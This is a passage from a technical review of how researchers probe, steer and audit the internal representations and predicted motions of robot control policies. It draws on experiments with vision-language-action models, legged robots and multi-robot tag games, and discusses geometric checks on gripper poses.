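For each model, the researchers took one successful simulated run and reran the planning at every point where the model had planned new movements. They used the original instruction, the name of an object absent from the scene, the name of another visible object, and a random sentence, and kept the images, the arm's state and the initial random numbers the same. They computed the mean squared difference from the original estimate at the same layer and pass.

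In all four models, naming an absent object in the instruction generally changed the estimates least, naming another visible object changed them more, and using a random sentence changed them most. The differences usually grew in later passes. So the instruction affects the computation of the action, although one run per model is a small sample. The measure also ignores direction, so a slightly different reach towards the original target, the ketchup bottle, counts in the same way as a turn towards the milk.

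Replacing the instruction with random sentences also lowered π0.5's success rate, from 98.2% to 64.9% on the grocery tasks and from 98.0% to 11.7% on tasks that differed in their goals. By an attention-based measure, the instruction accounted for 25.6% to 27.9% of the input to π0.5's action generator in these simulated tasks, and 9.7% on the real robot. The share in simulation is not negligible, so it alone doesn't explain why the arm picks the wrong object so consistently.

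The changes during fine-tuning on robot tasks are a more plausible clue to the failure. Before fine-tuning, π0.5's activations for the instruction clustered by the requested object. Afterwards, those in the middle layers clustered mostly by scene. If each training scene always has the same target, the model can choose the movement from the images alone, as with waypoints. The paper presents this shift as a pattern that accompanies the failure, not as a proven cause.

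### Why readable information can go unused

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reports a common belief that a linear probe reveals features the model itself uses, while a more complex probe may construct features that the model doesn't use. However, a linear probe can also find unused features, because the network's next layer may not use the same weights as the probe. The belief is tempting because that layer, like a linear probe, starts by computing weighted sums.

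SWAQ's humanoid policy receives 50 sensor readings, three per joint plus 11 others, so it controls 13 joints. Its last hidden layer has 128 numbers. If the output layer is linear, as is usual, at least 115 independent directions in that hidden layer have no effect on any joint target. A probe could read velocity perfectly from those directions, even though removing them would not change how the robot walks.

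Probe accuracy can be a poor guide to which activity affects a network's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied an image network that counts objects. Probes could read the count accurately from certain parts of the final layer, but replacing the activity there did not change the network's answer. Replacing activity in the middle layers did change the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from it. An auditor who searched only where probes score well would have missed the middle layers.

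In *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023) set the memory of recurrent walking policies to zero while the robots walked. The less robust policies kept walking, which the team attributes to a stronger reliance on current sensor readings. Those policies could evidently walk for a time without their memory, whatever a probe might have found in it.

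A researcher can still use a probe to decide where to intervene. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) fitted ridge probes for each component of a robot arm's action. They then removed the direction each probe had found from the network's activity to test whether the action depended on it.

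## Changing hidden activity to move a physical quantity

Removing a probe's direction from a network's activity is an imprecise test. If a robot falls over after losing its "yaw rate" direction (yaw rate is how fast the body turns left or right), it could be falling for many reasons. *Steering* is more specific. Researchers raise or lower activity along the direction while the robot runs and check whether the labeled quantity changes as expected. If raising the activity turns the robot left and lowering it turns the robot right, the activity affects how the legs move.

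### Policy Dissection, step by step

Neuroscientists have mapped which recognisable movements result from electrically stimulating particular spots in a primate's motor cortex. In *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2022) built the same kind of map for trained policies. Their method needs only recordings of the policy at work, without any retraining.

They first run the policy for five episodes and record the output of every hidden unit, together with physical quantities such as speed, height and yaw rate. A *short-time Fourier transform* then cuts each recording into overlapping windows of 64 control steps and measures how strongly the signal oscillates at each frequency in each window. Squaring the result gives a *spectrogram*. For every pairing of a unit with a quantity, they compute

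discrepancy = |spectrogram of the unit − spectrogram of the quantity|

The unit with the lowest average discrepancy becomes the quantity's "motor primitive".

To find out which way to push, they take the quantity's strongest frequency and measure the average phase difference p, which is how far one wave runs ahead of the other. From this they calculate

ρ = 1 − |2p| / π

which is 1 when the unit and the quantity rise and fall together, and −1 when one rises as the other falls. Finally, they overwrite the unit's output with c × ρ for as long as the movement should last. They usually choose the strength c by trying several values and watching the robot, though a feedback controller can also set it from the gap between the desired and actual quantity.

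Some movements need several units. A backflip by Cassie, a two-legged robot, requires stimulating the units for height, pitch and knee force, and a person decides in advance when the stimulation stops.

### Driving, obstacle courses and backflips

The driving test used policies trained in simulation on quiet roads, with about two other cars per map. The test roads had about six, plus traffic cones and broken-down vehicles. A person watched and could intervene, either by taking over the steering and throttle or by pressing keys that stimulated the units for speed and distance to the roadside. These are the results for a policy trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm:

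| Who drives | Success rate | Collision cost per episode | Steps of human input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 75% | 3.37 | 0 |
| Policy, with a person taking the wheel when needed | 92% | 0.32 | 30.6 |
| Policy, with a person stimulating units when needed | 95% | 0.05 | 2.6 |
| Person alone | 95% | 0.47 | 405.6 |

Most of the improvement comes from the person's judgement, since taking over the driving worked nearly as well as stimulating the units. Stimulating the units was more convenient, because two or three steps of key presses could start a lane change or a braking manoeuvre that the policy then carried out by itself. The units must therefore change speed and road position fairly reliably.

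Li and colleagues also tested a four-legged Unitree A1 that could sense only its own body and had learned only to run forward over bumpy ground. On a course full of trees, it covered a distance of 6.55 on its own and 16.94 when people steered it by changing the activity of its yaw and speed units. A policy that received depth images and was trained on the obstacle course covered 18.64. Cassie had also learned only to move forward, but stimulation made it crouch, stand on tiptoe, jump and flip backwards. The evidence for these movements is a demonstration on a parkour course, without success rates.

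The most precise test used ANYmal, a four-legged robot whose policy already accepted turning commands. The researchers set the turning command to zero and let a feedback controller adjust the yaw unit instead. The robot followed a changing heading about as accurately as with ordinary commands, but responded slightly later. All these experiments ran in simulation.

### Whether a unit that turns the robot represents turning

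Li and colleagues conclude that their method finds causes and not only correlations. That is right about what happens when someone changes a unit's activity, but matching by frequency is weak evidence of what the unit tracks in normal running. In a steady trot, almost everything repeats with the stride. If the yaw rate wobbles twice a second, so do the hip angles, the foot forces and probably most of the hidden units, and the spectrogram discards the phase that would help tell them apart. The unit that best matches yaw rate could be one that normally helps swing the left legs. Forcing it on would lengthen the steps on one side and turn the robot, but during a straight walk its activity would track leg swing rather than yaw rate.

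The match also depends on the quantity's units of measurement, because the formula compares raw power. Expressing yaw rate in degrees rather than radians per second multiplies its spectrogram by about 3,300, which could change which hidden unit is closest.

In a regular oscillation, the formula for the sign would give no direction to push in for a unit that fitted the paper's model perfectly. The paper models a unit as setting the quantity's rate of change, so that a speed unit produces acceleration. The rate of change runs a quarter of a cycle ahead of the quantity, so p is π/2 and ρ is zero. The demonstrations evidently work anyway, presumably because real units don't fit the model exactly and a person tunes the strength. The main experiments don't compare the chosen units with random ones or with the second-best match, so it is hard to say how much the matching contributes.

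During training, the speed unit's spectrogram came to resemble that of speed just as the success rate climbed. But this unit was chosen because it matched best at the end of training, so some improvement in the match was to be expected.

An auditor can learn more from the direction of the response than from the match. When Xie, Da and colleagues raised the Laikago's sideways velocity estimate, the robot moved the other way to compensate, as it should. In the driving policy, pushing the speed unit down slows the car, so the unit works like a command. An auditor would be wrong to read it as the policy's estimate of the car's current speed.

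### Finding speed and height through words

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, used a model's vocabulary to find hidden units for the speed and height of a robot arm's movements. Each feedforward layer of such a model adds up fixed vectors, one per hidden unit, with weights that depend on the input. These vectors lie in the same space as the model's final output, so a researcher can list the words that each one makes most likely. One vector's list included "slow", "slowest" and "calm". The team selected groups of vectors whose words related to speed or height and held their weights at a constant value while the model ran.

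The experiment used a model called OpenVLA on ten long tasks from LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks. The gripper's movements were 27.7% larger on average with "fast" vectors than with "slow" ones. That figure only compares the two groups, so it doesn't show which of them departed from normal speed. Vectors for "up" produced a mean displacement of 0.086 when they came from the later half of the network, compared with 0.007 when they came from the earlier half.

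For a physical UR5 arm, Häon and colleagues fine-tuned another model, π0-FAST, on demonstrations of low, medium and high lifts, all with the same instruction. Over ten runs each, the "low" vectors produced the lowest lifts, but the "high" vectors left the arm moving much as it did without steering. Similarly, the "slow" vectors worked, but the "fast" ones did little. They suggest that the model may already represent its ordinary movement as high and fast. Random vectors also changed little, which supports the idea that the words matter.

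This is a modest result for an auditor. The speed figures come from movements that the model predicted but the arm never executed, and there are no success rates to show whether a steered arm still completed its task. The "slow" group also combined three vectors for "slow" with three for "safe". The paper warns that a vector's meaning can shift between models and tasks.

### Choosing the quantity in advance

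A direction found through words has no scale, so nobody can use it to request a lift of 10 centimetres. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, started from the quantity instead. They fitted a linear probe to each layer's activity, averaged over all *tokens* (the image patches, words and other pieces that the model processes), and reused the probe's weights W for steering:

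shift = (limit − probe reading) × W / |W|²

The software adds this shift to every token, but only when the reading is outside the permitted range. If the upper limit is 0.10 and the reading is 0.13, the shift lowers the reading by exactly 0.03.

Because they named the quantities beforehand, they could score both how well the probes read them and how well changing the hidden activity controlled them. Across four models, the probes recovered the gripper's position with an R² of 0.81 to 1.00, and its commanded movements much less well. Most of these models receive measurements of the arm's own state, so the high position scores are unsurprising. The control test is more informative, and in π0 and π0-FAST, shifting one layer's activity along the probe's direction changed the commanded vertical movement smoothly, with less effect in later layers.

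In simulation with π0.5, the arm had to lift objects either at most 10 centimetres or at least 20 centimetres while carrying them. Across 100 runs per method, steering made the arm meet each limit far more often, and the arm still completed most of its tasks. Rewording the instruction hardly helped. With the word-based vectors, the arm met the upper limit in about 74% of runs and the lower limit in none, much like the lopsided result on the UR5. Clipping the commanded movement also worked well, so an engineer who only wanted to limit the height could do so without changing the hidden activity.

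The tests on a physical arm measured how it grasped an object or which object it chose, not height or speed. The table gives the share of runs with the preferred behaviour in these tests and in one simulated grasp.

| Preferred behaviour | Unmodified | Reworded instruction | Word-based vectors | Probe-based shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle at its base (simulated) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
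| Grasp a full coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Put a banana, not a fork, in the blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Put a glass bowl, not a plastic one, in the oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

Steering changed how the arm grasped the mug, but the arm still picked it up in every run. For the blender and oven, the researchers scored only which object the arm picked up, not whether it finished the task.

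The shift keeps the probe's reading inside its target by construction, but the arm took the mug by the rim in 13 of 50 runs. Someone watching the corrected reading would presumably have expected it to grasp the handle every time. Buurmeijer and colleagues state that their guarantee covers the reading, not the arm's behaviour.

### Sparse features for the stages of a grasp

Unlike a probe, a *sparse autoencoder* doesn't need someone to decide what to look for. It is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. People then name each feature by looking at the moments when it is most active. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, applied this method to π0.5 and steered it through layer 5, an early layer of its vision-language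 part.

One feature was active when the gripper was lined up above an object. Another was active while the arm carried an object and grew stronger near the destination. The team added each feature's direction to the activity from the tenth time step on, in three LIBERO tasks per feature. With the alignment feature added, the arm approached the object and hovered above it instead of grasping it. With the carrying feature added, the arm skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination, in one case pushing the basket out of the way.

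These results are striking, but they come from a handful of simulated runs without measured rates, and the steered arm no longer did its task. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, the same group reports steering a physical arm's choice of object. The feature names are also uncertain. Swann and colleagues think the carrying feature also encodes closeness to the goal, because it strengthens near the destination. If the policy used it as a measure of closeness, a high value should arguably have made the arm slow down or let go, as if it had nearly arrived. Instead the arm travelled to the destination, so the feature seems more like a trigger for carrying than a measure of distance.

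An automatic classifier labeled only 32 of the 2,044 active features in that layer as general and tied the rest to particular training episodes or scenes. Swann and colleagues acknowledge on their project page that a feature is not guaranteed to match a single human concept, so they use steering as a check. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) also treats steering as the test of whether a model uses a feature.

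A gripper's position has three coordinates, so a single direction in a model's hidden activity may not represent it well. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes features made of three directions each. In layer 23 of the model MolmoAct2, editing one such feature moved the predicted reach from the requested object to another at the opposite end of the table. The edit reproduced 99.7% of the shift produced by swapping in activity recorded when the model was predicting a reach to that other object. An ordinary single-direction feature reproduced 98.2%, so the extra dimensions made little difference in this test. The arm did not carry out the predicted movements.

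### A direction that predicts failure

In *RoboIRS*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) steered π0.5 along a direction that predicts task failure and has no kinematic meaning. For each task, they collected up to ten successful and ten failed runs and trained linear classifiers to predict failure from activity in the part of the model that generates actions. They then added the classifier weights to the activity at one token in each of 18 layers, during the last pass in which the model refines its planned movement.

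Changing the hidden activity, while leaving the model's own weights unchanged, raised average success from 44.4% to 66.2% on 15 simulated tasks with altered scenes or object positions. Changing it in a random direction gave 44.0%. On a physical arm, success at removing a memory module from a motherboard rose from 12 to 22 runs out of 50, and success at unplugging a USB connector rose from 6 to 16.

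Lei and colleagues chose the sign of each push by trial, and for 6 of the 15 simulated tasks and both physical ones they settled on pushing towards predicted failure. This is surprising because one would expect pushing away from the failure that the classifiers predict to help. In one of these tasks, picking up a can of soup after the objects had changed places, success rose from 39.3% to 90.0%. They attribute this to each direction encoding some factor that the task needs more or less of. They also caution that a direction that separates two outcomes need not cause them.

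The same caution applies to a probe for velocity or height. Its weights separate high values from low ones, but they don't necessarily point in the direction the activity moves when the robot speeds up. The effects also transferred unreliably. A direction fitted to the soup task with rearranged objects reduced success from about 59% to 46% on the same task with a changed background.

### Internal states the network never enters

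Successful steering rules out the worst case for a probe, in which the quantity can be read only from directions that the later layers ignore. It doesn't show that the controller uses the steered directions when it runs without intervention.

Suppose a policy's turning command is a + 2b, where a and b are the activations of two hidden units. In ordinary walking, a follows the turn the robot should make, while b is always zero because nothing in training activated it. Setting b to 0.5 turns the robot as sharply as adding 1 to a. The second unit therefore does very well on the steering test, even though it plays no part in the robot's ordinary turns.

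Training fits the later layers only to the activity that the earlier layers produce, so their response to any other activity is largely accidental. For example, Cassie's policy had only moved forward before the stimulated backflip, so there is no normal backflip activity to compare with. Although the flip is impressive as control, it is poor evidence about what the stimulated units do during a walk. Swann and colleagues found that π0.5 kept approaching and grasping objects even under strong steering, so sensible movement does not prove that the internal state is normal.

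One remedy is to insert activity that the network has actually produced. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* recorded π0.5's activity during one task and wrote it into the model while the model ran with a different scene and instruction. The arm followed the recorded task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes. In a related test on a physical UR10e arm, the paper's team moved the original object 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the recorded position and either picked up the wrong block or closed its gripper on nothing. The paper concludes that the activity encodes fixed coordinates rather than an object to find.

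That conclusion may be right, but the 99.6% is weaker evidence for it than it seems. In the simulated test, the researchers overwrote the last two of the 18 layers that generate actions, at every action token. This leaves very little computation between the recorded activity and the movement, so a faithful replay is not very surprising. Also, although each piece of inserted activity had once occurred naturally, it had not occurred in combination with the new scene.

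Another remedy is to compare the size of the imposed change with the activity's normal range. Suppose setting a yaw unit to 1.0 turns a robot at 0.5 radians per second, but in normal operation the unit varies only between −0.1 and 0.1. If the effect is proportional, the unit normally accounts for turns of up to 0.05 radians per second. A robot that routinely turns ten times faster must do most of its turning by other means. The steering studies covered here don't seem to report this comparison, although Buurmeijer and colleagues make the smallest change that brings the reading within its limits.

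A small addition to the ANYmal experiment would directly test whether the controller relies on the yaw unit for normal turns. Researchers could hold the unit at its average value while giving the robot ordinary turning commands. If the robot turned as well as before, the unit would not be necessary for normal turns, even though changing it can turn the robot. If the robot turned badly, the unit would probably matter, though holding it fixed can also put the network in a state it never normally enters.

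## Experiments that change the predicted motion and watch the action

A predicted motion is easier to test than a hidden neuron. A predicted waypoint, for example, is an explicit variable with known units, so researchers can change it and see whether the robot responds.

### An arm that ignored its waypoints

The most thorough test of this kind is in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, where Xie and colleagues turned π0.5 into a two-part system. A planner with 2 billion parameters outputs up to seven waypoints, each with a target configuration, a gripper state and a duration of 1 to 32 control steps. An action network with 300 million parameters then carries them out.

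An algorithm extracted the training waypoints from recorded demonstrations. It kept the few moments needed to reconstruct the path, plus every moment when the gripper opened or closed. In LIBERO's ten long simulated tasks, the median gap between waypoints was only 7 steps, or 0.35 seconds.

The action network refines random noise into actions, so different noise gives a slightly different movement. Xie and colleagues used that variation as the yardstick for *sensitivity*:

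S = typical action change when the waypoint changes / typical action change when only the noise changes

Here "typical" means the median over 64 recorded segments, with the images, instruction and arm state held fixed. The researchers erased the waypoint's endpoint by replacing the target configuration with the arm's current one, which made the waypoint a command to stay still. If new noise typically changes an action by 1 millimetre and erasing the endpoint changes it by half a millimetre, S is 50%.

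Their other measure, *utility*, covers whole tasks:

U = success rate with the intact plan − success rate with every endpoint erased

In the standard version, the action network receives the waypoint alongside the images and the instruction. Its sensitivity to the endpoint was 0.6%. Swapping the main camera image changed the actions by 281% of the noise yardstick, and swapping the instruction changed them by 158%. The arm completed 91.0% of 500 episodes with or without endpoints in its waypoints, so utility was zero.

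Adding four steps to the duration in the same waypoint did change the actions, by 19% of the yardstick. An auditor would therefore have to test each field of a waypoint separately.

An operator watching this arm would probably have found its waypoints convincing. The planner and the action network learned from the same demonstrations, so the arm would usually have moved roughly where the waypoint indicated, even though the waypoint had almost no effect on the arm's motion.

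### Why a strong response can be a shortcut

To connect the waypoint more directly to the action, Xie and colleagues calculated the displacement from the arm's current configuration to the target and fed it into every layer of the action network. They call this naive injection. Sensitivity rose to 348%, but the arm now completed only 15% of its tasks. A constrained version of this method did much better.

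| How the endpoint reaches the action network | S | Response to camera image, relative to standard | Success | Success with endpoints erased | U (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra input only (standard) | 0.6% | 100% | 91.0% | 91.0% | 0.0 |
| Also into every layer (naive injection) | 348% | 27% | 15% | 1% | 14 |
| Also into every layer, with constraints | 42.6% | 82% | 96.2% | 88.8% | 7.4 |

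Naive injection fails because each training waypoint comes from the same demonstration as the actions that the network has to copy, so the displacement to the waypoint is approximately the sum of those actions. If a demonstrator moved the gripper 35 millimetres in 7 steps, a network that receives the displacement and the duration can output 5 millimetres per step and be nearly right without using the images. Xie and colleagues call this the *displacement-integrator shortcut*.

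The shortcut works in training because the waypoint is always correct there. When the robot runs, the planner's waypoint can be slightly off, and the network has to use visual input to correct the arm's path. The naive network had largely stopped doing this, and all its failures were timeouts.

Sensitivity or utility alone would rank naive injection as the best of the three versions. That ranking is partly right for an auditor, because if the arm goes wherever the waypoint directs it, the waypoint explains its movements well, even though the controller is bad. Xie and colleagues therefore consider both measures together with the success rate and the response to images.

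The size of S also depends on how much the network's actions vary with the noise. The naive network's actions varied less than the constrained network's, which inflated its S. Its S was about eight times as high, but the underlying change in the actions was only about six times as large.

### What the constraints achieved

The constrained design, called normalized goal modulation, opens the extra route only while the actions are still mostly noise and closes it for the final refinement, which should depend on what the cameras show. During training, Xie and colleagues also added random errors to the endpoint but left the actions to be copied unchanged, and they hid the endpoint entirely 15% of the time. They had to treat the ordinary waypoint input the same way, because an exact endpoint there would have restored the shortcut.

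With these changes, the waypoint influenced the action, and the controller succeeded more often than the standard version. But the arm still completed 88.8% of its tasks when every waypoint specified no movement. An auditor could conclude that the waypoint matters to this controller, but not that the arm generally follows it.

Part of the explanation may be that the images and the instruction often leave only one sensible place to go. Erasure also creates an unusual input, because a demonstrated waypoint rarely coincides with the arm's current position, so some of the lost success could come from unfamiliarity rather than missing information. *What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (2026), which studies robot policies that predict future video, uses a gentler edit that mixes noise into the prediction while preserving its average and variance.

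Xie and colleagues trained each version only once, so nobody knows how much the results would vary between training runs. The naive version also used a different planner, which outputs a waypoint one number at a time instead of all at once. This difference probably matters little, since the two planners' success rates under standard conditioning differed by at most 1.4 points on any set of tasks.

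A more serious limitation is that they measured S and U only in simulation, where the waypoint describes the gripper's pose. On a physical pair of Rokae arms, the waypoint consists of 14 joint angles, and they did not repeat the erasure test there, so the paper does not show whether the arms use these waypoints. The faster planner predicted the next waypoint's joint angles with an average error of 0.112 radians (about 6 degrees). With that planner, the arms succeeded in 46 of 60 trials under standard conditioning and 51 of 60 with the constrained route, a difference too small to interpret.

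### Whether the action changes in the right direction

Sensitivity counts any change in the action, even one unrelated to the content of the edit. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) found such changes in DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes out its reasoning before it moves a simulated arm. Deleting the reasoning changed the gripper command in 18.6% of action chunks, and replacing it with gibberish changed the command in 22.2%. Reversing the sentence about whether to close the gripper on the target changed the command in only 18.8% and shifted the gripper's closest approach to the target by a tenth of a millimetre. The model's actions depended on the presence of normal text but did not follow its meaning.

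A waypoint could fail in the same way, and the published values of S can't rule it out. A better test would give the robot a different but equally sensible destination and check whether it goes there. The model in *MolmoAct* (2025) suits this test because a user can draw the gripper's intended path on the camera image, and the model bases its next actions on the drawing.

### Swapping one route for another

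In *Proprioceptive Sketches as Long-Horizon Intent for Generative Action Policies*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a policy for a pair of UR3 arms by changing its planned route. The policy predicts the next 16 actions and a *sketch*, the predicted path of the joints until the task is finished. Only the actions go to the motors. The sketch is a smooth curve defined by 12 to 16 control points. It contains no timing, so an arm that pauses halfway has the same sketch as one that doesn't.

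One network refines both the sketch and the actions from noise, with the sketch slightly ahead. Information passes from the sketch to the actions but not back, so the sketch can't be a summary of actions the network has already chosen. However, the network could still use the images and joint positions to produce the actions without relying on the sketch.

On the physical arms, adding the sketch raised successes from 38 to 60 out of 80. A simulated test, in which the policy pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, helps show where such gains come from. The block covered 69% of the target without a sketch, 75% when the network predicted a sketch but could not use it to choose actions, and 79% with the full design. Learning to predict the sketch therefore accounted for 6 of the 10 points gained, as with the predictions that Pan and colleagues used only in training. The remaining 4 points are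 no larger than the typical variation between checkpoints, and each figure comes from a single training run.

Access to a prediction can make a policy perform worse. In *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, policies that could read their predicted video did about 15% better on altered scenes than matched policies that couldn't, but 2% to 4% worse on a benchmark that resembled their training.

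Wang and colleagues tested the sketch's effect directly in a task where the arms hand over a loaf of bread near a barrier, and the left gripper can pass in front of the barrier or behind it. They froze one moment of the task, kept the images, joint positions and action noise the same, and replaced a sketch of the front route with one of the back route. This changed the gripper's predicted position after eight steps (one second) by 10.5 millimetres, compared with 8.5 for new action noise and 1.5 for a different sketch of the same front route. The back-route sketches also moved the gripper further back, as expected if the policy uses the sketch as a route.

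This test avoids some problems of the steering experiments on hidden units. The network itself had generated the inserted sketches, and the same-route swap had only a small effect, so swapping alone does little damage. However, the evidence comes from one moment in one episode, and the arms never carried out the altered actions. Wang and colleagues also don't report how closely the arms later followed the sketches, which an operator would need to know before treating a sketch as a forecast of where the arms will be in 20 seconds.

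### Steering a humanoid through its predicted states

On legged robots, the nearest equivalent comes from *PredActor* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a system designed for steering. It controls a Unitree G1 humanoid with a network that predicts the next 20 control steps (0.4 seconds) of joint commands and body states, including the positions and velocities of 30 body parts. Within the network, information can pass from the predicted states to the joint commands but not back. *DiPLO* (2026) describes the same one-way arrangement in a baseline modelled on BeyondMimic. *HWAM* (2026) also refines predicted states and actions together and sends only the actions to the low-level controller.

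To steer the robot, the software defines a cost, such as the gap between the predicted and desired velocity. After each refinement pass, it changes the predicted states to reduce that cost:

steered states = predicted states − scaled gradient of the cost

For example, if the network predicts 0.6 metres per second and the operator wants 1.0, the software might raise the prediction to 0.8. This doesn't directly change the joint commands. They can change only at the next pass, when the network takes the steered states as input, so steering would have no effect if the commands didn't depend on those states. The version that runs on the robot's own computer makes only two passes per control step, so a change has one pass to affect the command the robot is about to execute, although the partly refined plan also carries over to the next step.

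In simulation, this method brought the robot within 0.6 metres of 44 out of 45 destinations, which is good evidence that the predicted states affect the legs, and in the right direction. One-way attention alone doesn't guarantee such results. Ye and colleagues built a version of an earlier design, Diffuse-CLoC, with the same attention pattern. It reached none of the 45 destinations, or 15 with text commands added, and the robot often fell early.

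The test is less informative about how closely the robot's motion matches the predicted states. If the steering lasts long enough, a robot can reach its destination even when raising its predicted speed by 0.2 metres per second makes it only 0.05 metres per second faster. A log would also be harder to interpret during steering, because the steered states combine the network's prediction with the operator's request.

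An auditor would also want to know whether the robot relies on the predicted states when nobody is steering it. Ye and colleagues retrained the policy without them, using three training runs for each version. In push tests, the robot stayed up for 53.5% of the test period on average with the predicted states and 48.7% without. Its motion matched the text command in 53.8% of the scored windows with them and 39.7% without. Recovery after a push was better without them (19.3% against 4.3%). The 95% confidence intervals for these differences and for the other measures of behaviour all include zero, so the comparison is too small to show whether the states help an unsteered robot.

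The destination and joystick tests all ran in simulation. On the physical G1, Ye and colleagues tested recovery from pushes and transitions such as standing to walking, and 27 of 30 trials succeeded. They warn that stronger steering could take the network outside the conditions it was trained on.

### Correcting named variables in a game of tag

The idea of overwriting a robot policy's named variables dates back to at least 2023. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues trained teams of robots to defend a goal in a game of tag. The named variables, or concepts, were the distance and relative angle of each opponent, whether an opponent was close enough to tag, which opponent to chase, and the attackers' strategy (left, right or random). These describe the opponents rather than the robot's own future motion, but the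 experiment also tested what happens when someone changes them.

One policy chose its actions from the concepts alone. Another used only three of the concepts, leaving out distance and angle, but also had a *residual* path, a side channel of 23 unnamed numbers. Zabounidis and colleagues added a step that reduces the correlation between the residual and the concepts, to limit leakage between them. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) later noted that no earlier work seemed to have measured how well such methods reduce this leakage.

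In simulation, changing a concept had the effect its name implies. When the researchers set a policy's concepts to indicate that an opponent was within range, the policy became much more likely to attempt a tag. When they set the defenders' concepts to indicate that the attackers were coming from the left, the team moved left.

Overwriting can also reveal leakage, because a policy that relies on extra information in its concept estimates should perform worse when the true values replace them. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) tried this on similar policies and found a slight drop in reward, which suggests that the estimates mostly carried the true values, with some leakage.

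Zabounidis and colleagues then ran the policies on small wheeled robots without further training, and the estimates became much worse. For the concepts-only policy, the typical error in an opponent's relative angle rose from about 18 degrees in simulation to 107 degrees, and the defenders won 25% of their 20 games. When software corrected every wrong concept estimate at each step, they won 95%.

Correction did not help the policy with the residual path. It won 10% of its games without correction and none with it, a difference of two games that could easily be chance. Zabounidis and colleagues suspect that the residual also carried information distorted by the move to real robots, which nobody could correct. That is plausible, but this policy also lacked the distance and angle concepts, and those turned out to matter most when the researchers corrected only some of the concepts in the concepts-only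 policy:

| Concepts corrected on the real robots | Games won |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Range, target and strategy | 20% |
| Distance and angle | 80% |
| All except strategy | 60% |
| All | 95% |

The residual policy's three concepts were range, target and strategy. Correcting those three didn't help the concepts-only policy either, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the residual path from the effect of the missing concepts. In simulated games with five robots per team, correction raised the win rate by 8 points for each policy, but neither gain was statistically significant.

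Partial corrections may also do harm. In the table, correcting range and target as well as distance and angle seems to have lowered the win rate from 80% to 60%. The difference is only four games out of 20, but Verghese and colleagues found the same kind of harm when they corrected bird classifiers one concept at a time.

Someone investigating the concepts-only team's lost games could still conclude fairly firmly that the defenders had badly misjudged where their opponents were, and that correcting only the distances and angles was enough to win most of the games.

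## What audits and monitors have done with these quantities

Some checks on a named quantity work no matter why the controller produced it. A short program can block a joint target outside the joint's range before it reaches the arm. It can also compare the commanded speed with the permitted speed. For example, two targets 0.05 seconds apart that differ by 0.2 radians command an average speed of 4 radians per second.

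Such checks suit arms that follow their targets closely. On a walking robot with soft gains, a target can jump by half a radian in one 20-millisecond step while the joint moves much more slowly than the 25 radians per second this implies, and BeyondMimic's targets can lie outside a joint's range when nothing is wrong. For these robots, the program has to check measured positions and torques instead. The program also has to check the numbers that reach the motors. A speed limit on the waypoints in Xie and colleagues' standard arm controller would not have protected anyone, because the arm moved almost the same way without their endpoints.

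### Two grippers holding one box

In *How Well do Diffusion Policies Learn Kinematic Constraint Manifolds?*, Foland, Cohn and colleagues (2025) used a geometric check on a *diffusion policy*, which refines random noise into a sequence of movements. The policy controls two KUKA arms that carry a box from a table to a shelf. While both grippers hold the box, their position and orientation relative to each other must stay constant, or the box may slip.

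The policy outputs joint angles, so the check first computes where those angles would put each gripper. It then compares the grippers' relative pose in the predicted actions with their relative pose at the latest observation. Foland and colleagues checked predicted rather than measured angles so that the low-level controller and contact forces could not hide the policy's mistakes. The check could also run before the arms move, which is useful to an auditor. However, the control software interpolates between predicted actions, and the interpolated commands can break the constraint even when the predictions satisfy it. A safety check would therefore have to cover every command, but the study scored only the predictions.

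During data collection, software locked the grippers' relative pose, so the original demonstrations satisfied the constraint almost perfectly. The team also made noisier copies of these demonstrations, trained 16 policies on different amounts and qualities of data, and ran each policy 200 times in simulation. They then trained one policy for the physical arms. The table gives average errors in the predicted relative pose.

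| Training data | Position error | Orientation error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 exact demonstrations | 1.38 cm | 2.04° |
| 200 exact demonstrations | 1.22 cm | 1.80° |
| 50 of the noisiest demonstrations | 1.74 cm | 2.36° |
| 200 of the noisiest demonstrations | 1.30 cm | 1.87° |
| 100 demonstrations on the physical arms | 0.81 cm | 1.04° |

Even with exact demonstrations, the simulated policies missed by more than a centimetre. The physical arms still delivered the box in 73% of trials, including 13% in which one gripper lost its hold. Foland and colleagues credit flexible grippers and a strong grip for absorbing small errors. They point out that a policy can complete the task while pressing on the object hard enough to damage it, which a success rate would not show.

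The check is a poor predictor of success, though. The policy trained on 50 exact demonstrations delivered the box with both grippers more often than the one trained on 200 of the noisiest demonstrations, although its average error was slightly larger. This is possibly because the added noise drifted slowly, while the check measures error anew from each observation. If the grippers drift apart by a millimetre in each of 30 successive predictions, each prediction shows only a millimetre of error, but the grippers end up 3 centimetres out. Foland and colleagues chose this measure because the policy receives only the last two observations and so has no record of the original grasp. That makes it a fair test of the policy, but an auditor should also compare each prediction with the first grasp to catch slow drift.

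The check measures position error without relying on an explanation of the policy's decision, so investigators can't use it to determine whether the camera images, the training data or something else caused the error.

### Overriding a walking robot's commands

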